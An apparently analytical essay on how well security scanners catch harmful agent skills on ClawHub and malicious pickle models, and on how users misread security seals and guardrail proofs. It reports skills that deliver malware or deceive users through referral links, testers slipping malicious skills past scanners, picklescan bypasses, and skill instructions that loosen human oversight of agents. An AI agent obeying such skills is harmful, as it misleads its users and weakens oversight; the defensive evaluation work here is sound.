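In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills in a snapshot from 31 May 2026. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own organisations' tools. Any two of the three scanners shared at most 10.4% of their combined flags, although the researchers had expected the scanners to flag many of the same skills. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, had flags from all three. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner.

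| Scanner | All skills flagged | Clean skills flagged | Suspicious skills flagged | Malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analyser | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 47.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| Number of skills | 67,453 | 41,743 | 25,504 | 206 |

The headline figures exaggerate how much the scanners disagree, because SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills and the other two flag fewer than 8% each. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser flagged, but even if it had flagged all of them, the two would have shared only 13.5% of their combined flags. When only one scanner flagged a skill, it was SkillSpector 91% of the time.

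VirusTotal and the static analyser disagree more clearly. They flag similar numbers of skills but have only 586 in common, or 6.5% of their combined flags. If they flagged skills independently, they would have about 340 in common.

VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%, but SkillSpector's figure is low because most of its results are missing. It has no result for 192 of these skills, and it flagged all 14 of the others. Fewer than 2% of all skills lack a SkillSpector result, so the missing results are unlikely to be an accident. ClawHub may have blocked most of the malicious skills before SkillSpector ran. Koc and colleagues instead attribute the difference in rates to what each scanner inspects, since antivirus engines examine the bundled files while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and permissions. The scanners do differ in this way,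 but the 6.8% doesn't measure the effect of that difference.

The 72.8% is not a detection rate either, because the labels are automated verdicts, not ground truth. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, with VirusTotal's result as part of its input. A flag from VirusTotal therefore made a malicious verdict more likely, and a harmful skill that both missed would be labeled clean. Koc and colleagues call the labels a "silver standard" and say they measured agreement between scanners, not correctness. They also say they withheld from this release the labels for skills that people had confirmed as malicious.

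The categories are broad. ClawScan labelled one browser tool malicious because it openly promotes bypassing websites' bot checks, which may not harm the person who installs it. A clean skill that copies the user's meeting notes to their own computer got a SkillSpector risk score of 100. Koc and colleagues consider both the clean label and the score correct, because a SkillSpector warning describes the access a user is granting and isn't an accusation against the publisher.

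### Comparing the scanners with human judgement

To measure how often the scanners were wrong, Xiong and Zhang asked two annotators to label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The annotators decided whether each skill raised a concern that deserved human review and then resolved their disagreements. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| Scanner | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
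|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 39% | 19% |
| VirusTotal | 75% | 15% |
| Static analyser | 78% | 5% |

A skill can need review without being malicious, so some of the skills VirusTotal missed are ones an antivirus engine isn't meant to catch. But 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged still needed review.

The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review and that all three scanners missed about 37 of those, or 35%. The language-model scanner on its own missed 39%, so adding the other two caught very few more of the skills that needed review. It also raised the share of acceptable skills with at least one flag from 19% to about 31%.

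Koc and colleagues conclude from the low overlap between scanners that a marketplace needs several layers of scanning. That may be right for malware, which VirusTotal is designed to find. But low overlap alone doesn't establish this, because two scanners can also disagree when one raises false alarms, and counting flags doesn't show which harmful items each scanner missed.

Xiong and Zhang's pool contains only 276 of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners had covered, and it includes only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. The miss rates may be quite different for the rest of ClawHub.

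Other marketplaces have a similar problem with false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh marketplace. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one, and just 33 were flagged by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then took 2,887 cases from several sources that two scanners had both rated risky. An AI model compared each skill with the software project it came from, to see whether the project explained the alarming behaviour. Only 15 cases still looked suspicious. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all benign. Most of the flags were probably false alarms, although 18 clean results are compatible with a true rate of harmful projects as high as 15%, and an attacker can make a project look respectable.

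Some false alarms arise because scanners check whether a skill is malicious rather than how it affects human oversight. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested two open-source scanners, SkillSpector and one from Cisco, on instructions that loosen or tighten human oversight of an agent. In most configurations, 23 to 29% of the flags fell on instructions that tighten it. The researchers then asked the language model behind the scanners about oversight instead of malice, and its F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner. The scanners were not built for this task, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

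### Harmful skills that ClawHub did not block

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that remained available on ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. Three delivered malware, and users could still download one of these in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly disclosed it in March. A fourth had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before everyone else.

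The fifth skill is a real counterpart to the dishonest finance agent. Its publisher presented it as an adviser that compared banks, brokers and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. But it sent every recommendation through the publisher's referral links, and the publisher could change the recommended products after people installed it. A fact-checker like Loki could have approved each recommendation, because the deception was about the agent's reason for making it.

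OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from the five. Its parent company also sells products that compete with such checks. Still, the five show that harmful skills stayed available while the checks were running.

In June 2026, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reported that its testers had got malicious test skills past several marketplaces' scanners. It also reported that three of the four skills took less than an hour to make and that reading the scanners' source code had helped.

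ClawHub has since become more open and has changed its checks. In July, OpenClaw made the software available to everyone, including a configuration matching the one ClawHub was running (*ClawScan*, 2026). Researchers who find a malicious skill can report the sensitive details privately and propose a better configuration publicly. Attackers can also download the configuration and test malicious skills against it.

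The set of scanners has also changed. In September, OpenClaw's audit page listed VirusTotal, SkillSpector and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page no longer listed VirusTotal, so the overlap figures from May describe a combination of scanners that ClawHub no longer advertises. According to the page, A.I.G can't inspect one type of file, and ClawHub rejects any skill containing such files until Tencent fixes the problem. This exact rule makes up for a known weakness in the scanner, but it also turns away some harmless skills.

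### Picklescan and the two effects of openness

Picklescan, an open-source scanner for AI models, has a longer public record. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can run commands on a computer as soon as someone loads it. Picklescan checks the file for dangerous commands before it is loaded. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, uses Picklescan alongside other scanners.

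In early 2025, the software security company Sonatype found four flaws in picklescan that could let a malicious model pass. The maintainer fixed all of them shortly after Sonatype's report, according to the company's *Bypassing picklescan*. JFrog reported three more on 29 June. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*, a corrected version came out on 2 September and JFrog published its findings on 2 December, so users had three months to update before the details became widely known. OSV's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another way past the scanner, published in February 2026. GitLab lists version 1.0.3 as the fix.

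This history is the best argument for publishing a scanner. Outsiders could examine it, and everyone who installed the new versions benefited from what they found. But an attacker could have found the same flaws first and kept quiet, and the public record wouldn't show it. Each fix is also public, so attackers can learn from it about a weakness that remains in every copy nobody has updated.

The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of whether an open scanner is weaker than a closed one, because it depends on how many people looked for flaws and how hard they looked. A closed scanner with no reported flaws might be excellent, or it might have had no outside reviewers. Openness can help both researchers and attackers find flaws. Separating these two effects would require knowing how many flaws attackers found and used before researchers found them, and no marketplace publishes that number.

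Running several scanners protects against such flaws only when the scanners don't share them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* records one flaw that affected Picklescan, another scanner called ModelScan, and Hugging Face's online scanners for pickle files. Hugging Face displays the most severe label any of its scanners gives, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), so users also see every scanner's false alarms.

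Model scanners can raise many false alarms. In *DITTO* (2026), Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless models (25.4%). The rate for ordinary uploads may be lower, because some of these models came from a collection that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and all three scanners in the test flagged every harmless model in it. *PickleBall* (2025) reports only 16 false alarms from the model scanners it tested, but every scanner missed some malicious models, and one missed 40 of 84. As with Llama Guard, a scanner's error rates depend heavily on the test set.

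Developers can avoid much of this problem by limiting what a file can do. Sonatype recommends formats such as Safetensors, which store a model's numbers and can't run commands. PickleBall keeps the pickle format but restricts what a model can do while it loads, which stopped every malicious model in the test. Such restrictions can be too tight. Fickling, which permits only a short list of operations, flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it scanned in *DITTO*'s test.

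The finance agent has no equivalent of Safetensors, because no format for ordinary prose excludes misleading advice.

### What field data cannot show

Nobody knows how many harmful skills or models passed the scanners unnoticed. Published estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that are malicious vary widely. Koi found that 12% of the skills it audited were malicious, *ClawdPwned* identified 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 2%, and ClawScan labelled 0.3% malicious in May. The audits used different definitions, and ClawHub was removing harmful skills in the meantime. *Technical Report* (2026) counts 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand, but says this is not the total because they didn't have time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

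Even a complete review of the flagged skills would not find the unsafe skills that the scanner passed. To estimate the miss rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of skills that had passed, examine each one closely and run it in isolation to see what it does. Xiong and Zhang come closest to this, but their annotators judged the skills by their files and did not observe the skills in use.

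It is also unclear whether results from malware scanning predict how content classifiers behave. Malware is easier to recognise in some ways. Attackers reuse programs and servers, so one confirmed case helps antivirus companies find others, and a tester can run a suspicious program and watch it steal a file. A misleading answer about a share provides neither kind of evidence and is easy to reword. In other ways content is easier to classify, because the classifier receives the whole answer, while a skill's effect depends on what the agent later does with it. The miss rates on ClawHub are therefore no substitute for testing Llama Guard or Loki against a dishonest developer.

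Marketplaces also allow outside inspection, a safeguard that private chats lack. Unit 42 could find the referral scheme because the skill was on a public website, where outsiders could download it and read its instructions. The finance agent's instructions are secret and its answers go to one customer at a time, so an outside researcher would have nothing to examine unless customers kept and shared its answers.

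## How people read security seals and what may be claimed for them

The finance agent's customer has to decide alone what a valid proof means. Jin and colleagues did not test how often users mistake a valid proof for proof of safety, and nobody else appears to have published a study of how people interpret guardrail proofs. The closest evidence concerns other signs of security, such as the padlock in a web browser.

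### A "mathematically proven" financial adviser

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the running case. In it, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. One group read that the adviser was an AI mathematically proven to function correctly. The others read about an AI certified by TÜV (a well-known German inspection body), an AI with no stated checks, or a certified human.

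| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated checks | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The proof did not raise trust, and the differences in investment between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. People felt they understood the proven adviser better than the unchecked one, but the questionnaire measured only their confidence in their understanding, which may have been mistaken.

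This result is weak evidence that guardrail proofs are harmless. The money was imaginary, and the participants read only a short explanation of mathematical proofs of software. They also hadn't asked for a proof, whereas a customer who asks the finance agent for one already thinks it matters.

### The browser padlock

For years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts data sent between browser and site. The padlock meant that nobody on the network could read or alter the data, but a fraudulent shop could have one too.

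In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the browser's padlock icon meant. Only 11% chose the secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, such as that the site was safe to enter data on, and 30% didn't choose it at all. The researchers conclude that 89% had misconceptions. That figure may be somewhat high, because they counted "the website is secure" as a wrong answer, and a person who understood the padlock might also tick it. But in a separate survey reported in the Deccan Herald, 63% of 463 people said they knew or thought they knew what the padlock meant, and only 7% gave the right meaning.

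The Google survey also showed people an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, with a neutral settings icon in its place, or with no icon. It asked whether they would probably continue with an order, both before and after they saw Chrome's security information page, which stated that the connection was secure.

| Icon | Would continue, everyone | Would continue, those who had mentioned the padlock or its absence | The same people after the security page |
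|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Neutral icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| None | 50% | 17% | 78% |

The last column suggests that precise wording will not solve the problem. An accurate statement about the connection made most of the doubters willing to buy from a shop they knew nothing about. Their response was partly reasonable, since some of them had probably feared an unencrypted connection, but encryption is no evidence that a shop will deliver the goods.

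Google tried redesigning the padlock in 2016. In 2021, Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark announced an experiment with a neutral icon, and in 2023 the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Google would make the change. Google's two main reasons were that HTTPS had become normal, so the padlock no longer drew attention to anything special, and that nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) also used HTTPS. The new icon arrived with Chrome 117, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

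A guardrail proof could mislead people as the padlock did, because a dishonest developer can obtain one as easily as a phishing site can obtain encryption. But the padlock was a wordless picture that everyone saw, while a proof comes with text and, in Jin and colleagues' demonstration, mostly on request. The survey also prompted people to think about trust, which von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect people rarely do in ordinary browsing. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to guardrail proofs, but people will probably still mistake a narrow technical guarantee for a judgement of character.

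In the 2021 experiment, Chrome kept its "Not Secure" warning on sites without encryption. Agent platforms could likewise show only a warning when a proof is missing, but the survey suggests that this would drive customers away from honest developers who can't afford the proof. Many people in the survey turned away from a legitimate shop when they didn't see the padlock.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

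Any site could use encryption, but a seal awarded by a certification body might be expected to keep dishonest sites out. Many websites displayed such seals in the 2000s, and TRUSTe was the best-known issuer. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million of the most visited sites against data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form to measure the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

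| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Economists call the cause adverse selection, in which an offer open to all sellers may attract mostly bad ones because buyers can't see quality. Customers already trust a respected shop, so it gains little from a seal. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains more, and it can buy the seal on the same terms if the certifier hardly checks.

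Edelman derives from Bayes' rule the condition for a seal to be good news:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In the TRUSTe data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less if it had the seal. The share of untrustworthy members also seems to have grown. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were.

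TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four offenders Edelman had named were no longer members and that a database error had put a third on its list. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, partly answered these objections by pointing out that overly strict tests would raise the figures for sites both with and without the seal. The gap also remained when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

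BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Both bodies charged up to $7,000 or $8,000 a year, so scrutiny explains the difference between them better than price does. However, BBBOnLine's good result could be luck, since it rests on three bad sites where the ordinary rate would predict seven. Its stricter programme stayed small and later closed to new applicants.

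### When a guardrail proof attracts the wrong developers

A TEE is much stricter than TRUSTe was, because developers who skip the guardrail can't get a valid proof. Among developers who do run it, only differences in what they gain from the proof and what they give up to get it separate the honest from the dishonest.

Jin and colleagues expect the trust that honest developers gain in a suspicious market to outweigh the cost. But paying may be worthwhile for a dishonest developer too. The server in their experiment costs about $140 a month, so $20,000 in savings taken from one misled customer would pay for nearly 12 years of proofs. A hobbyist who gives an honest agent away may decide that $140 a month is too much, so a flat price can deter an honest developer more than a dishonest one.

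Suppose that 5% of developers are dishonest, and that 60% of dishonest developers buy guardrail proofs, compared with 20% of honest ones. Then 13.6% of developers with proofs are dishonest, compared with 2.6% of those without. The starting figures are invented, and no data exist yet on who adopts guardrail proofs. The danger is greatest where customers read the proof as a promise of safety, harm shows up late, and banned developers can return under new names. Bad financial advice fits the first two conditions well, and many chat platforms probably fit the third.

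A burden deters dishonesty when it falls mainly on dishonest developers. A developer could put down a deposit and lose it if customers show that the agent misled them, which would cost an honest developer little. Exact rules, such as a transfer limit, also burden mainly the developers who want to break them. A dishonest developer would also have less reason to buy a proof if customers understood how little it covers.

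### Workado's 98% accurate detector

That understanding depends partly on what developers may say in their advertisements. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. In 2025 it settled a case with Workado, which sold a classifier that judged whether a text was written by AI and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the underlying model was free to download. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

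Workado took its figure from the students' tests on academic text. It did no tests of its own, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written items. It missed the other 46.8%, close to Llama Guard's 46% miss rate on chatbot messages.

Accuracy and recall are easy to confuse, and the FTC itself called the 53% an "accuracy rate" in its press release.

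Under the FTC's final order of August 2025, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. It must keep its test data and protocols, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses. This would be a good checklist for anyone who advertises a guardrail. But customers may not see any of this material. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online, but the final order does not include it. The FTC also declined requests from two advocacy groups to require independent testing.

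The order binds only Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it covers only AI-content detectors. But the complaint rests on a general ban on deceptive practices in commerce, and the order covers claims made "expressly or by implication". Advertising a finance agent as "cryptographically fact-checked" would be hard to defend by that standard, because many customers would take the phrase to mean that the advice is true, even if every word could be justified.

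### An accurate claim for the finance agent

An honest developer who runs Loki could publish the following statement with each answer if the signed data include the question. Jin and colleagues' chat demonstration leaves the question out of the signed data.

> **A fact-checker screened this answer. In a small test, it missed about one false answer in five.** Loki, version [number], with the code hash [hash], checked this answer to your question of [date and time] before we sent it. Amazon Web Services signed the proof that our published program ran. In a test on 50 answers to general factual questions, Loki let through 19% of the false answers and blocked 39% of the true ones. Because the test was small, the share of false answers it misses could be from 6% to 38%. We have not tested it on financial advice, or against someone trying to get false answers past it. Loki did not check whether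 this advice suits you or leaves out something important, or whether we profit from it. Other companies run the language model and the web search, and the proof does not cover their work.

Loki caught 81% of the false answers but judged only about 72% of all the answers correctly, so it would be wrong to shorten the claim to "Loki is 81% accurate". The developer would repeat Workado's mistake if it presented even the correct figure as a result for financial advice.

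The miss rate belongs in the first line, because many people will read no further. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, only half of those who saw the padlock chose it. The limits should also be stated explicitly. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of TEEs on 966 people. Most answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer but struggled when they had to infer it. The best explanations used plain language and named a specific attack that a TEE prevents. Those explanations were about protecting personal data, so the result is only a guide, but it suggests that few customers would infer that a fact-checker does not assess the developer's motives.

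The version and date matter because a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has lapsed. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined AI-written study materials that a tutor had checked. Students used the "verified" label as a shortcut, which was reasonable while a tutor they knew did the checking. The paper warns that the label could keep reassuring them after the checking became careless, and recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. An attestation can supply part of that record automatically, but it doesn't provide a new accuracy test when the agent's subject changes.

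Whether customers would understand this wording is unknown, but a developer could test it at little cost. One group of volunteers would see a false answer with a plain "verified" badge, a second would see the same answer with the full claim, and a third would see only the answer. The developer would then count how many people in each group believed the answer and how many would invest.
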